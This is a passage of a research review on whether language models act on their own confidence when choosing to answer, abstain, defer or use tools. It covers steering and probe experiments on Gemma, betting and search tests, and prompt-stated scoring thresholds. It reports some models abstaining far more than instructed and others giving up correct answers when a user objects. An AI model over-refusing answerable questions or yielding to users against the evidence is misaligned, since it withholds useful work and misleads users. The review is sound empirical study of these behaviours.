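The prompt also included the advice that it is better to be safe than sorry, which encourages abstention without mentioning confidence. This may help explain why DeepSeek skipped 82% of the questions, even though it got 67.7% right when it had to answer.

*The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids the first problem by using two prompts. The model answers the first, then decides in response to the second whether to output that answer to the user or abstain. It is therefore deciding about its own answer, and the second prompt doesn't imply that the right option might be missing.

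Kumaran and colleagues have a partial reply of their own, because their Phase 4 prompt drops the warning and asks about confidence directly.

### Thresholds stated in the prompt

In Phase 4, the prompt told the model to estimate, without writing the number down, the probability that its answer would be judged correct by an oracle, a model that knows all the right answers. If this probability was above a stated threshold, the model was to answer. Otherwise it was to choose "5", which now meant asking the oracle for advice. This choice is a deferral, although the paper still calls it abstention. The threshold ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. The analysis covers about 10,000 decisions for Qwen and 11,000 for each of the other models.

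GPT-4o abstained (chose "5") more often when the threshold was higher and when its Phase 1 confidence was lower, with about equally strong effects. The threshold alone gave a pseudo-R² of 0.105. Adding confidence raised it to 0.241, but adding difficulty instead raised it to only 0.141. This is better evidence than Phase 2 that abstention is related to doubt, because the prompt no longer gives the model a reason to look for a missing answer.

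The fitted rule is easiest to read as an equation for the threshold at which GPT-4o is equally likely to answer or defer:

threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

The researchers call the 1.80 the scale, meaning that one extra point of confidence offsets 1.80 points of threshold. They call the −97.6 the shift, and it reflects a strong bias towards choosing "5". A calibrated model that followed the instruction exactly would have a scale of 1 and a shift of 0. Solving the equation for confidence shows how far GPT-4o was from this.

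| Threshold in the prompt | Confidence at which GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or defer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 54% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 80% | 99% |

According to the fitted rule, GPT-4o would defer about half the time at 54% confidence, even when the prompt told it to answer if it was more than 0% confident. At thresholds above about 82%, it would usually defer no matter how confident it was. The chance of deferring also rose very gradually with the threshold, with a 31-point increase raising it only from 50% to 73%.

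Kumaran and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o behaves as if mistakes are worse than unnecessary abstentions. The prompt allows another possible explanation. Its oracle is always right and can be consulted without penalty, so a model optimizing only for the user to get a correct answer would defer every time. GPT-4o's bias toward abstaining may reflect a compromise between always deferring and following the instruction about the threshold.

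The other models weighed confidence and threshold quite differently.

| Model | Scale | Shift | Threshold of indifference at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | −97.6 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | +1.0 | 53.5% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | −8.5 | 75.7% |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | −52.3 | 67.1% |

The figures in the last column leave out the part of the regression that depends on difficulty, so they apply only to questions that GPT-4o never got right. They make DeepSeek look close to ideal, which is how the paper describes it. On a question of average difficulty, however, DeepSeek's point of indifference would be at a threshold of about 97%, so it answered much more readily than it should have. For GPT-4o and Qwen, accounting for difficulty changes the figure by only about three points.

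Gemma's figures also depend on the choice of prompt. With the wording used for the other models, it chose "5" less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no significant effect. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Adding one line to the prompt had a similarly large effect on the model that Moon trained to follow thresholds. Gemma can therefore combine confidence with a threshold under a favourable prompt, but this result doesn't show that it usually does.

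The researchers varied only the threshold in this phase, so they can say that the stated threshold caused the change in behaviour. The link with confidence is still a correlation, as it was in Phase 2. To show that confidence itself affects behaviour, they had to change it.

### Steering confidence inside Gemma

The researchers used Gemma 3 27B in Phase 3 because they needed access to the activations. They derived the steering direction by contrasting two groups of 25 questions, all of which Gemma had answered correctly. The margin between confidence in the best option and confidence in "5" was wide in one group and narrow in the other. The researchers balanced the groups so that the direction wouldn't simply favour one of the four option numbers.

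They then gave the model 500 other questions with the Phase 2 prompt and added the direction, or its reverse, to the residual stream at one layer at a time. At the strongest setting, the added vector was 6% as long as the residual stream. The effect peaked at layer 31 of 62.

Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%, both averaged over layers 30 to 40. Steering the activations therefore had a causal effect on how often Gemma abstained, which correlation alone could not have shown.

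Steering Gemma towards low confidence made it skip more questions without making it much better at choosing which ones to skip. As the share of questions it answered fell from 93% to 33.5%, the accuracy of its answers rose only from 53.7% to 59.2%. If its answers otherwise stayed the same, about 51% of the answers it stopped giving were correct, compared with 53.7% if it had dropped answers at random.

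Adding the same vector to every question should leave the questions in much the same order of confidence, so this doesn't count against the claim that steering changed confidence. But if a model abstains whenever its confidence is below a threshold, adding ten points to its confidence on every question has the same effect on its behaviour as lowering the threshold by ten points. The researchers therefore couldn't tell from the abstention rate which of the two they had changed, and they used a mediation analysis to find out.

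### The mediation analysis

A mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through some intermediate quantity. Kumaran and colleagues considered two.

1. The confidence shift is the change in the probability of the best real option, minus the change in the probability of "5". If steering raises the best option by 0.10 and lowers "5" by 0.05, the shift is 0.15.
2. The policy shift is meant to capture a change in the threshold. The researchers fitted one curve relating the best option's probability to abstention without steering, and another with steering. The policy shift for a question is the difference between the two curves at that question's probability.

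Each unit of steering strength changed the log-odds of abstaining by −0.82, more than halving the odds. The researchers estimated the part of this effect that passes through the confidence shift by multiplying the effect of steering on the shift (0.11) by the effect of the shift on the log-odds (−5.15). Using unrounded figures, this gave −0.55, or 67% of the total. The policy shift accounted for −0.22, or 26%. The researchers conclude that steering worked mainly by changing confidence and left the threshold largely unchanged.

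After the researchers allowed for both shifts, a direct effect of −0.32 remained, equal to another 39% of the total effect. The three parts add up to −1.09, a third more than the total. The researchers correctly explain that the parts need not add up to the total in a logistic regression, so "67% of the effect" should not be taken literally.

A more serious problem is that the confidence shift is barely distinct from the decision. Gemma always output its most probable token, so it abstained whenever "5" was more probable than the best real option. The gap between these two probabilities determines the decision, and the confidence shift is the change in that gap. The shift would therefore predict abstention no matter how steering worked.

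This could mislead. Suppose an intervention only doubles the weight Gemma gives to "5" relative to the other tokens, leaving the scores of the four real options unchanged.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Best real option | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Other three options | 0.15, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.12, 0.08, 0.08 |
| "5" (abstain) | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The model now abstains. The confidence shift is (0.32 − 0.40) − (0.40 − 0.25) = −0.23, so the analysis would record a large loss of confidence. But the best option still has 53% of the probability given to the four options, so the model's confidence in it relative to the other three hasn't changed. Its probability fell only because the probability of "5" rose and all five have to add up to 1. The same constraint explains at least part of the strong negative correlation (−0.89) that the researchers found between changes in the best option's probability and changes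 in the probability of "5".

One way to avoid this would be to measure confidence among only the four real options. The researchers did this when they compared Phases 1 and 2, but the mediation analysis uses the probabilities with "5" included.

### What the steering direction contains

The direction has a similar problem. In the wide-margin group, the average confidence was 0.64 in the best option and 0.12 in "5", the option to abstain. In the narrow-margin group, it was 0.29 and 0.27. The margins differ by 0.50, and 0.15 of this comes from the difference in confidence in "5". In the narrow-margin group, Gemma was close to abstaining on an average question. The direction could therefore represent either how sure Gemma is or how close it is to abstaining.

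Kumaran and colleagues derived the direction from the Phase 2 prompt because only that prompt offers the option to abstain, and researchers who steer models usually derive the direction from the same kind of prompt in which they will use it. They argue that this contrast captures the confidence the model uses for its decision. Because they used only questions that Gemma had answered correctly, the direction can't simply separate right answers from wrong ones, or answers from abstentions.

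This is a reasonable defence of the direction as a way of changing behaviour, but it doesn't show that the direction represents confidence. Their Phase 4 results give a reason for doubt. When they plotted GPT-4o's decisions against its Phase 1 confidence, that confidence and the stated threshold each had a clear effect. When they used its Phase 4 confidence instead, the threshold made little further difference, because that confidence already reflected it. They therefore call confidence measured in Phase 4 "post-decisional". The confidence they used to build the steering direction also came from a prompt that offered abstention, so it may be post-decisional too.

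The mediation result hardly changed when the researchers controlled for difficulty, using either GPT-4o's accuracy on each question or Gemma's own. Easy questions are therefore less likely to have produced the effect, but this control doesn't separate confidence from the decision. The researchers also point out that steering worked best in the middle layers, which suggests that it acted on something the model computes before its final output. But an early tendency to abstain could also be located in those layers.

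*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) derives a direction for abstention from purpose-built pairs of datasets, then adds or subtracts it to strengthen or suppress abstention. Phase 3 uses the same procedure and has the same expected effect, so its confidence direction could instead be an abstention direction. Finding both directions in the same model would show how much they overlap. A better test would be to derive the confidence direction from Phase 1, where "5" is not an option, and see whether it changes abstention in Phase 2.

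### What Gemma's activations contain before it answers

The researchers used Phase 1 activations for a different purpose, which was to train linear probes to predict Gemma's confidence. They took the activations at the colon after "Answer", when Gemma had read the question and options but had not yet replied. One set of probes predicted its log-probability confidence after temperature scaling, and another predicted the verbal confidence it later gave for its answer.

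At layer 37, the probes explained 58% of the variation in log-probability confidence and 39% of the variation in verbal confidence. They predicted each measure much better than the other measure did. Once the researchers accounted for the activations, neither measure helped predict the other. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that both measures only partly reflect a richer internal representation.

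The first result is not surprising, because the network computes its token probabilities from the activations at that position. The share explained rose to 74% at the last layer, just before the output. The result for verbal confidence is more informative, since the rating came from a separate run. It shows that information about how Gemma will later rate its answer is present before Gemma answers. But it doesn't show that there is a single representation of confidence, because the probes for the two measures may read different features at the same position.

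Verbal confidence also predicted abstention in all four models after the researchers controlled for log-probability confidence, even though it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.60, not far above chance. The researchers suggest that abstention depends partly on a second-order evaluation of the kind that many researchers think underlies human confidence, but acknowledge that the results don't establish this. Verbal confidence may instead measure something closer to willingness to commit to an answer, a possibility that later experiments have examined directly.

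The researchers also trained probes on activations at the last token of the question, before Gemma had read the options. These couldn't predict either kind of confidence at any layer, so it's unlikely that the original probes were just detecting certain kinds of question. It also means that the confidence in this experiment arises when the model compares the options. A person can often tell whether they know who won an award before seeing a list of names, and Kadavath and colleagues could train a model to make a similar estimate from the question alone. Gemma may have such an estimate too, but these probes were trained to predict its confidence in one of four options, which depends on the other three. The result fits the suspicion that choosing "5" in Phase 2 was largely a judgement about the options.

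Neither measure of confidence seems to capture most of what determines abstention. Together, the two measures predicted whether Gemma would abstain in Phase 2 with an AUROC of 0.72. Information in the Phase 1 activations that neither measure explained predicted abstention on its own with an AUROC of 0.77. Controlling for the full set of probabilities over the four options lowered this only to 0.75, as did controlling for difficulty, retrieval and embeddings. This information also isn't hidden knowledge of which answers are correct. A probe for correctness reached an AUROC of only 0.59, and the part of its prediction that confidence didn't explain predicted abstention no better than chance.

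Gemma had no option to abstain when the researchers recorded these activations, so the signal can't be a record of a decision it had already made. It could be an estimate of whether answering is warranted, but that estimate would have to be largely unrelated to whether the answer is right. It could also be a judgement that none of the options fits, or a learned tendency to hesitate over certain kinds of option list. Kumaran and colleagues leave open what the signal is.

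## Do better calibrated models defer more consistently?

Confidence weakly predicts which questions GPT-4o skips. If a model's calibration came from an internal estimate that it also used to make decisions, better calibrated models should act on their confidence more consistently. The few studies that compare calibration and consistency across models show no strong overall relationship, but they cover too few models to rule one out, and some of their measures would not have detected one.

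*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison. It tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral Small, GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study measured each model's confidence, then observed what the model did in three settings: betting on forecasting questions, choosing whether to use a search tool, and responding to a user who said its answer was wrong.

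The researchers used token probabilities in all three settings. For forecasts, they compared the probabilities of "T" and "F" when asking whether an event would happen. For answers the model had already given, they used P(True). They used stated confidence only for betting and searching. They used repeated sampling only for user objections, and only with the three open models (Llama, Gemma and Mistral).

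### Betting on forecasts

The betting questions came from the forecasting site Metaculus. One was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. The market probability was 0.454, so a Yes share cost 45.4 cents and would pay a dollar if the event happened. Each model was given $100 and had to place a bet.

Suppose a model's confidence in Yes is 0.554. Yes is then underpriced, and the best bet depends on the goal in the prompt. If the goal is to maximise expected money (linear utility), the model should bet all $100 on Yes. If it is to maximise the expected logarithm of its money, which penalises heavy losses, the model should follow the Kelly criterion. For a confidence p above the market price m, the share of its money to bet is

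(p − m) ÷ (1 − m) = (0.554 − 0.454) ÷ 0.546 = 0.183

The model should therefore bet $18.30 on Yes. A $10 bet on No would be on the wrong side and $28.30 away from the best bet. Pal and colleagues scored both the direction and the distance, which can be at most $200.

They first checked that the models could bet sensibly on a fair coin. Six of the seven always chose the right side, and Gemma chose the wrong side in two of four conditions. (One of the two worked examples in the coin prompt is wrong. It recommends betting $13.30 on No where the Kelly criterion gives $40.)

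The models did much worse on 366 real forecasting questions. The direction of their bets matched their confidence at most 79% of the time for every model, goal and confidence measure. The GPT models bet on the wrong side more than half the time. With the logarithmic goal, most models' bets were further from the best bet than a bet of zero would have been.

The directions a model chose under the two goals had a correlation of about 90%, so the bets were not random. Something other than the measured confidence seems to have influenced them consistently, possibly the prompt. The sample prompt for real questions includes one worked example, a bet on Yes, whereas the coin prompt has an example for each side. A model that copied the Yes example would bet consistently but often against its own forecast.

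The direction score also treats near ties like large disagreements. At a market price of 0.454, a model should bet Yes if its confidence is 0.46 and No if it is 0.45. The models saw the market price only when they bet, and a model that then accepted it as the best available estimate would have no reason to prefer either side, but the prompt still required a bet.

### Searching and responding to objections

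The search setting is closest to deferral. Pal and colleagues gave the models 400 trivia questions and a tool that would return "reliably correct answers", to be used only if the model was unsure. They expected only that a model would search less often when it was more confident, without assuming any particular threshold.

To score this, they sorted each model's answers by confidence into ten equal groups and calculated the share of questions in each group that the model answered without searching. The consistency score is the rank correlation between confidence and that share. It is 1 if the share rises from every group to the next and −1 if it always falls.

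Most scores were positive but well below 1, and those for Llama's token probabilities and Mistral's stated confidence were close to zero. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) similarly found no consistent relationship between how often models could answer correctly without tools and how often they used them. The models often used tools even on questions they answered correctly more than 90% of the time on their own.

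The score shows the direction of a trend but not its size. A model scores 1 if the share of questions it answers directly rises by 2.5 percentage points per group, from 77.5% in its least confident group to 100% in its most confident. A model whose share rises steadily from 10% to 100% also scores 1. With only ten groups, a single score of up to about 0.65 could plausibly arise by chance.

In the third setting, the model answered a question and a simulated user told it the answer was incorrect. The researchers calculated the same score from the share of answers the model kept, using code, factual, science and mathematics questions. The average score based on token probabilities was 0.88 for GPT-4o Mini, 0.84 for GPT-4o, 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04 for Llama.

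Giving way to an objection differs from deferring out of doubt, because the model doesn't pass the question to anyone and may change its answer because its training rewarded agreeing with users. The objection may also be good evidence. Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 answers, and a user objects to 9 of the 10 wrong answers and 9 of the 90 right ones. Half of the objections are justified, so an objection should make the model much less confident. A high score in this setting shows that a model gives up its less confident answers more readily, but not that it would have asked for help with them.

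### Calibration, ability and consistency

Pal and colleagues then tested whether more consistent models were also better at the task or better calibrated. A positive number in the table means they were.

| Setting and confidence measure | Correlation with task performance | Correlation with calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Betting, token probabilities, linear utility | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Betting, token probabilities, logarithmic utility | 0.64 | −0.25 |
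| Betting, stated confidence, linear utility | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Betting, stated confidence, logarithmic utility | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Search tool, token probabilities | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Search tool, stated confidence | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| User objection, token probabilities | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| User objection, repeated sampling | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.51 | 0.17 |

Pal and colleagues conclude that consistency is largely separate from calibration. But the correlations between the two, which average 0.17, differ between settings. The four from betting average −0.09 and the other four average 0.44. In the search setting, the only one that involves deferral, both correlations are moderately positive.

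These correlations are imprecise because they cover at most seven models, and only three in the repeated-sampling row. With seven models, the 95% confidence interval for a single correlation of 0.17 runs from about −0.7 to 0.8, and for 0.51 it runs from about −0.4 to 0.9, so we can't conclude from these data that ability predicts consistency better than calibration does. Averaging eight correlations doesn't help much, because they come from the same few models. For betting, the researchers also had to measure calibration on a different set of 127 questions whose outcomes were known.

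The relationship is also weak partly because of how calibration and consistency are measured. In the search and objection settings, the consistency score depends only on the order of a model's confidences, not on whether its answers are correct. Recalibration can therefore lower a model's ECE without changing its consistency score.

The researchers also compared the three ways of measuring confidence.

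| Confidence measure | Average ECE | Average consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.428 | 0.472 |
| Stated confidence | 0.127 | 0.361 |
| Repeated sampling | 0.117 | 0.614 |

Stated confidence was much better calibrated than token probabilities but predicted the models' actions less well. However, the methods' averages cover different settings and models. Repeated sampling may have the highest consistency because its average excludes betting, where the models did badly.

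Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a separate test on ten models in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* Their prompts stated a penalty for mistakes, and they measured how often each model's choice to answer or abstain matched the best choice given its stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode was the best calibrated model at high penalties, with an ECE of 0.474, but it was also the least consistent, with only 12% of its choices matching. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an ECE of 0.726, and 62% of its choices matched. Across all ten models, the rank correlation between calibration and consistency, calculated from the published figures, is about −0.25.

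Overconfidence raises the consistency score, so this result doesn't show that good calibration makes models less consistent. The models almost never abstained, although at a penalty of 10 they should have answered only when they were at least 91% confident. A model that always answers is scored as consistent whenever it reports at least that much confidence, even if its answer is wrong.

Other evidence casts doubt on the link with ability. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to keep or withdraw each answer immediately after giving it. The study measured how much more often each model withdrew wrong answers than right ones. The more accurate models were generally less selective. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, ranked 13th for accuracy but second for selective withdrawal. Four Gemini models kept at least 95% of their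 answers, whether right or wrong.

Cacioli tested each model only once, so some of these differences may be noise. In a separate task, the models could ask for a hint or decline before answering. Across 20 models, the correlation between selective withdrawal and answering directly in this task was 0.17. The confidence interval, from −0.29 to 0.57, is too wide to show whether the two abilities are related.

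### The Delegate Game

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested deferral more directly with a task called the Delegate Game. Each of 17 models first took a test alone. In the game, the model saw 50 other questions, along with its own earlier answers and a record of which questions a teammate had answered correctly. It could then answer each new question itself or pass it to the teammate, with the goal of maximizing the team's correct answers.

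The model therefore had to compare its own chance of being right with the teammate's. Almost all the models handed over more questions to a more accurate teammate, so they took the teammate's record into account. Here we need to know whether they handed over the questions they were less likely to get right themselves.

A model could choose which questions to hand over by how hard they look, without assessing its own knowledge. Ackerman measured several cues to difficulty, including the subject, the type of answer, the length of the question and, for the science questions, how difficult people had rated them. For models that provided token probabilities, he also asked what share of college-educated people would know the answer. He then calculated partial correlations, which measure how strongly two things are related after allowing for these cues.

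The partial correlation between whether a model got a question right on its own and whether it chose to answer it was at most 0.3 for every model on all four sets of questions. Correctness therefore explained at most 9% of the variation in decisions that the cues left unexplained. Many models had a statistically significant correlation on at least one set, but few did on all four. Newer models generally did better, although Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 without reasoning were disappointing.

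Correctness is a demanding test because a model's confidence may be a poor guide to it. The models' token probabilities predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.5 to 0.75. When Ackerman replaced correctness with the entropy of those probabilities, which is higher when a model is less sure, the partial correlation with the decision whether to answer reached nearly 0.5. Entropy was significantly related to the decision on both multiple-choice sets for most of the models for which he had token probabilities.

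Surface cues often influenced deferral at least as much as the models' own uncertainty did, and sometimes in the wrong direction. For example, several models deferred more often on factual questions with numerical answers, even though they were more accurate than average on those questions. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted deferral were associated with higher accuracy.

Another way to judge deferral is by the team's score. If a model and its teammate are each right half the time, independently of each other, the team scores 50% by always relying on one of them. A model that knew exactly which questions it would get right could answer those and hand over the rest, raising the team's score to 75%. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than both always answering and always handing over, gaining 5.4 percentage points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones.

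Another weakness of the multiple-choice version is that the model can hand over when it is unsure without any part of the network estimating whether it should answer. This can happen because the letter for handing over competes for probability with the letters for the options. Suppose handing over always has a probability of 0.30. The model answers if one option has 0.55, but hands over if the options have 0.20, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.15. The same could happen with option "5" in the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues.

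To avoid competition between answer and deferral tokens, Ackerman had some of the more successful models choose whether to answer or defer before they gave any answer. The relationship between uncertainty and deferral was weaker but generally remained, so token competition probably doesn't explain all of it.

### Why actions and confidence come apart

A model's confidence might change with the context. Ackerman, like Pal and colleagues, measured confidence in one prompt and behaviour in another, so neither can exclude this possibility. Ackerman found direct evidence of such changes. When models chose to answer in the Delegate Game, their answer differed from their earlier one nearly 30% of the time.

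A change of context can't explain every mismatch, because the confidence and the decision still often conflicted when Wang and colleagues asked for both in the same response. Average confidence also barely changed as the penalty rose, so the models weren't adjusting their confidence to fit the stakes.

Another possibility is that the measured confidence isn't the estimate that influences the decision. The best evidence comes from Llama's responses to objections on factual questions, where its consistency score was 0.64 with repeated sampling and −0.89 with token probabilities. Both scores were calculated from the same decisions to keep or change an answer, so at least one of the two measures is a poor guide to whatever produced those decisions. Pal and colleagues find this explanation convincing, but they also think that models may have no fixed internal confidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge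 that they can't rule out a hidden estimate that fits the decisions better. However, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) is some evidence against this explanation, because models' reported confidence was more closely related to whether they committed to an answer than to whether it was correct.

A model might also have a suitable estimate and use it badly. Researchers can test this by giving the model a probability instead of measuring its estimate. In the coin toss, where the probability was given, most of Pal and colleagues' models bet on the right side. A general inability to bet therefore doesn't explain those models' failures on real forecasts.

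*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) supplied probabilities for more realistic decisions, such as predicting whether a lender would approve a loan. The prompt might say that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 were approved. The model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or hand the decision to a person. All eight models handed over fewer decisions as the stated accuracy rose, but the accuracy at which they handed over half of them varied widely. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B it was above 100%, meaning that the fitted share of decisions it handed over stayed above half even at a stated accuracy of 100%.

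The models in that comparison weren't told how bad a mistake would be, so no threshold was wrong. The spread in thresholds shows that models given the same information use different rules. In another condition, the models were also told that a mistake was four times as bad as involving a person, which makes 75% the correct threshold. Qwen3.5-9B still made the right choice only 63.9% of the time without extended reasoning and 78.8% with it.

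Poor decision-making is the most likely explanation for those errors. The prompt contained everything the model needed, so neither a change of context nor a badly measured belief readily explains them. The remaining doubt is whether the model used the figure as its own chance of being right, since it may have estimated that it would do better or worse than the simple rule behind the figure.

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models on arithmetic problems with a calculator and factual questions with a search tool. It counted a tool as necessary for a question if the model had failed at least once in ten attempts without it. By this standard, the models made the wrong choice on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. The standard is strict, since a model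 that answers correctly nine times in ten without the tool still counts as wrong if it doesn't use it.

Cheng and colleagues trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether the model needed a tool. In the two models they traced in detail, most errors occurred when the probe was correct but the model did the opposite. When they used the probe to decide whether to use the tool on new questions, Qwen3-8B's errors fell from 41.6% to 9.4% on arithmetic and from 30.5% to 19.9% on factual questions. A change of context can't explain these errors, because the probe read the activations just before the model acted, so useful information was present in the same context as the decision.

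*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mismatch in a model moving through a simple maze. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but still tried to move in that direction. But the reports came from separate runs, and the researchers don't claim to have identified the cause of each failure.

Cheng and colleagues interpret their result as a gap between knowing and doing. But they trained the probe on each model's record of right and wrong answers, so it may combine information that the model never combines. This is a particular concern in arithmetic, where longer expressions are usually harder and a probe could succeed by detecting their length. On factual questions, where the wording reveals less about difficulty, the probe was less accurate and reduced errors by less. These results rule out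 a simple lack of information, but they don't show that the model had estimated whether it should answer and then failed to act on that estimate.

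## Does deferral respond to the stakes or to the wording of the prompt?

A model may have useful information about its chance of being right and still use a poor rule to decide whether to answer. Researchers can examine this rule by asking the same question several times and changing only the threshold.

If a model decides whether to answer by comparing its confidence with the stated threshold, its coverage should fall or stay the same as the threshold rises, and it should never answer a question that it declined at a lower threshold. We can check both predictions without knowing the model's confidence, but they assume that the stated threshold doesn't change that confidence. A model can also pass both checks without comparing anything, for example by answering every question or none.

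### Stating the scoring rule in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues first proposed a penalty for mistakes. Their 2026 version instead gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t points for an abstention. Answering still has the higher expected score only when the model's probability of being right is above t.

Four models from 2025 all abstained more on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA as the threshold rose. Moon quotes the models' scores on the penalty scale, where a mistake loses 3 points at a threshold of 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9, and a model that always abstains scores 0.

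| Model | Score at 0.75 | Score at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 |
| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 |

The score on this scale equals coverage × (accuracy − t) ÷ (1 − t), where accuracy is the share correct among the answers given and t is the threshold. A negative score therefore means that accuracy was below the threshold. Since coverage can't exceed 1, Claude Opus 4.5's score of −1.01 at a threshold of 90% implies that at most 80% of its answers were correct. The maximum possible accuracy is lower for the other three models.

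Like the students in Koriat and Goldsmith's experiment, these models adjusted in the right direction but not far enough. The scores don't show why, because a model that followed the rule exactly but was overconfident would also score below 0.

### The effect of one added line

Moon tried to separate the effect of the threshold from the effect of the wording. The study used four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3), each saved after fine-tuning on examples, after preference training and at release, which gave 12 checkpoints. The checkpoints answered 500 short factual questions under Kalai and colleagues' 2026 rule, with and without the added line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

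| Average abstention | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, adding the line to the prompt raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Under the rule, the models should have been more cautious when the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

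An abstention rate of 93% leaves little room for an increase, which might explain the flat bottom row. But abstention in the top row fell, even though it had plenty of room to rise. Moon also tested four other models that abstained on 38% to 66% of the questions with the added line, and their abstention rose by at most 3.4 points.

The checkpoints were also inconsistent on individual questions. Across five thresholds, without the added line, they declined some questions at one threshold and answered them at a higher one. The released OLMo 3 did this on 40.1% of questions, and its two earlier checkpoints did so on 30% or more. The other nine checkpoints did so on between 1.4% and 8.6%, but most of them rarely abstained, so they had fewer chances to reverse a decision. The released Tulu 3 was inconsistent on 8.2% of questions, though it abstained on only about 5% at the 0.75 threshold.

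Moon acknowledges that these reversals may not all be failures to apply the rule. The threshold in the prompt might itself change a model's confidence, and a small change in wording can reverse a close decision.

Other changes of wording also mattered more than the value of the threshold. Every prompt in the next table either states a 75% threshold or gives points that imply one, except the prompt that only gives permission to abstain.

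| Prompt | Average abstention |
|---|---|
| 2026 rule, preceded by "Keep your reply to a few words." | 9% |
| Instruction to answer only if more than 75% sure | 10% |
| 2026 rule | 20% |
| 2025 rule, with a penalty of 3 points | 24% |
| 2026 rule in other words, with the points for each outcome | 35% |
| Permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold | 55% |
| 2026 rule and the "I abstain" line | 91% |

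The "I abstain" line both names a way to abstain and restricts the form of the reply. The request for a short reply only restricts the form, and it lowered abstention. Naming a way to abstain is therefore the more likely reason that the "I abstain" line raised it.

Despite the flat rate, the abstentions under the added line were not random. At a threshold of 0.75, the checkpoints answered about 9% of the questions and got 84% of those right, compared with about 47% when they had to answer everything. When Moon picked the same number of questions by P(True), the accuracy was not clearly different. These results fit a model with a strict cut-off that doesn't move when the prompt states a new one, but they could also come from a habit of answering only questions about well-known people and places.

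### When the prompt supplies the probability

A model might ignore the threshold because it has no usable estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. To test this, Moon gave each checkpoint its own earlier answers to 50 questions, each with a stated probability that the answer was correct and the scoring rule. For each question, the checkpoint then either gave the answer or abstained.

If a model's stated probability is 70%, it should answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9, whereas at 95% it should answer at both. Moon measured how much less likely a checkpoint was to answer at 0.9 than at 0.5 when the right decision changed, and subtracted the same difference for cases where it didn't. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The average score was 0.037. A model with correctly placed thresholds could score 0.22 even if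 its likelihood of answering changed gradually around them, so gradual changes alone don't explain the low average.

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 moved the released OLMo 3's cut-off, the stated probability at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain, from 55% to 68%. The students in Koriat and Goldsmith's study, who had to rely on their own confidence, moved their cut-off nearly twice as far for a similar change in the optimal cut-off.

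Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave their own P(True) about as much weight as the probability in the prompt, which weakens the probe. A model that discounts the supplied figure may abstain or answer for reasons unrelated to the threshold. When Moon removed the question and the answer and posed only the numerical decision, the average score rose to 0.18, and the Tulu 3 checkpoints scored between 0.30 and 0.51. These models can evidently do part of the calculation, but they rarely do it when the prompt includes a real question.

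A model that does well on the probe may still not apply the same rule to its own answers. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 on the probe and Phi-4 scored 0.31. But when they had to judge their own chance of being right, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points, respectively.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also supplied a probability in their experiments, which show when extended reasoning helps. The table gives the share of decisions that were correct, assuming a mistake is four times as bad as involving a person.

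| Model and reasoning | Prompt doesn't state the cost of a mistake | Prompt states it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, no extended reasoning | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, extended reasoning | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, minimal reasoning | 64.7% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium reasoning | 73.2% | 87.1% |

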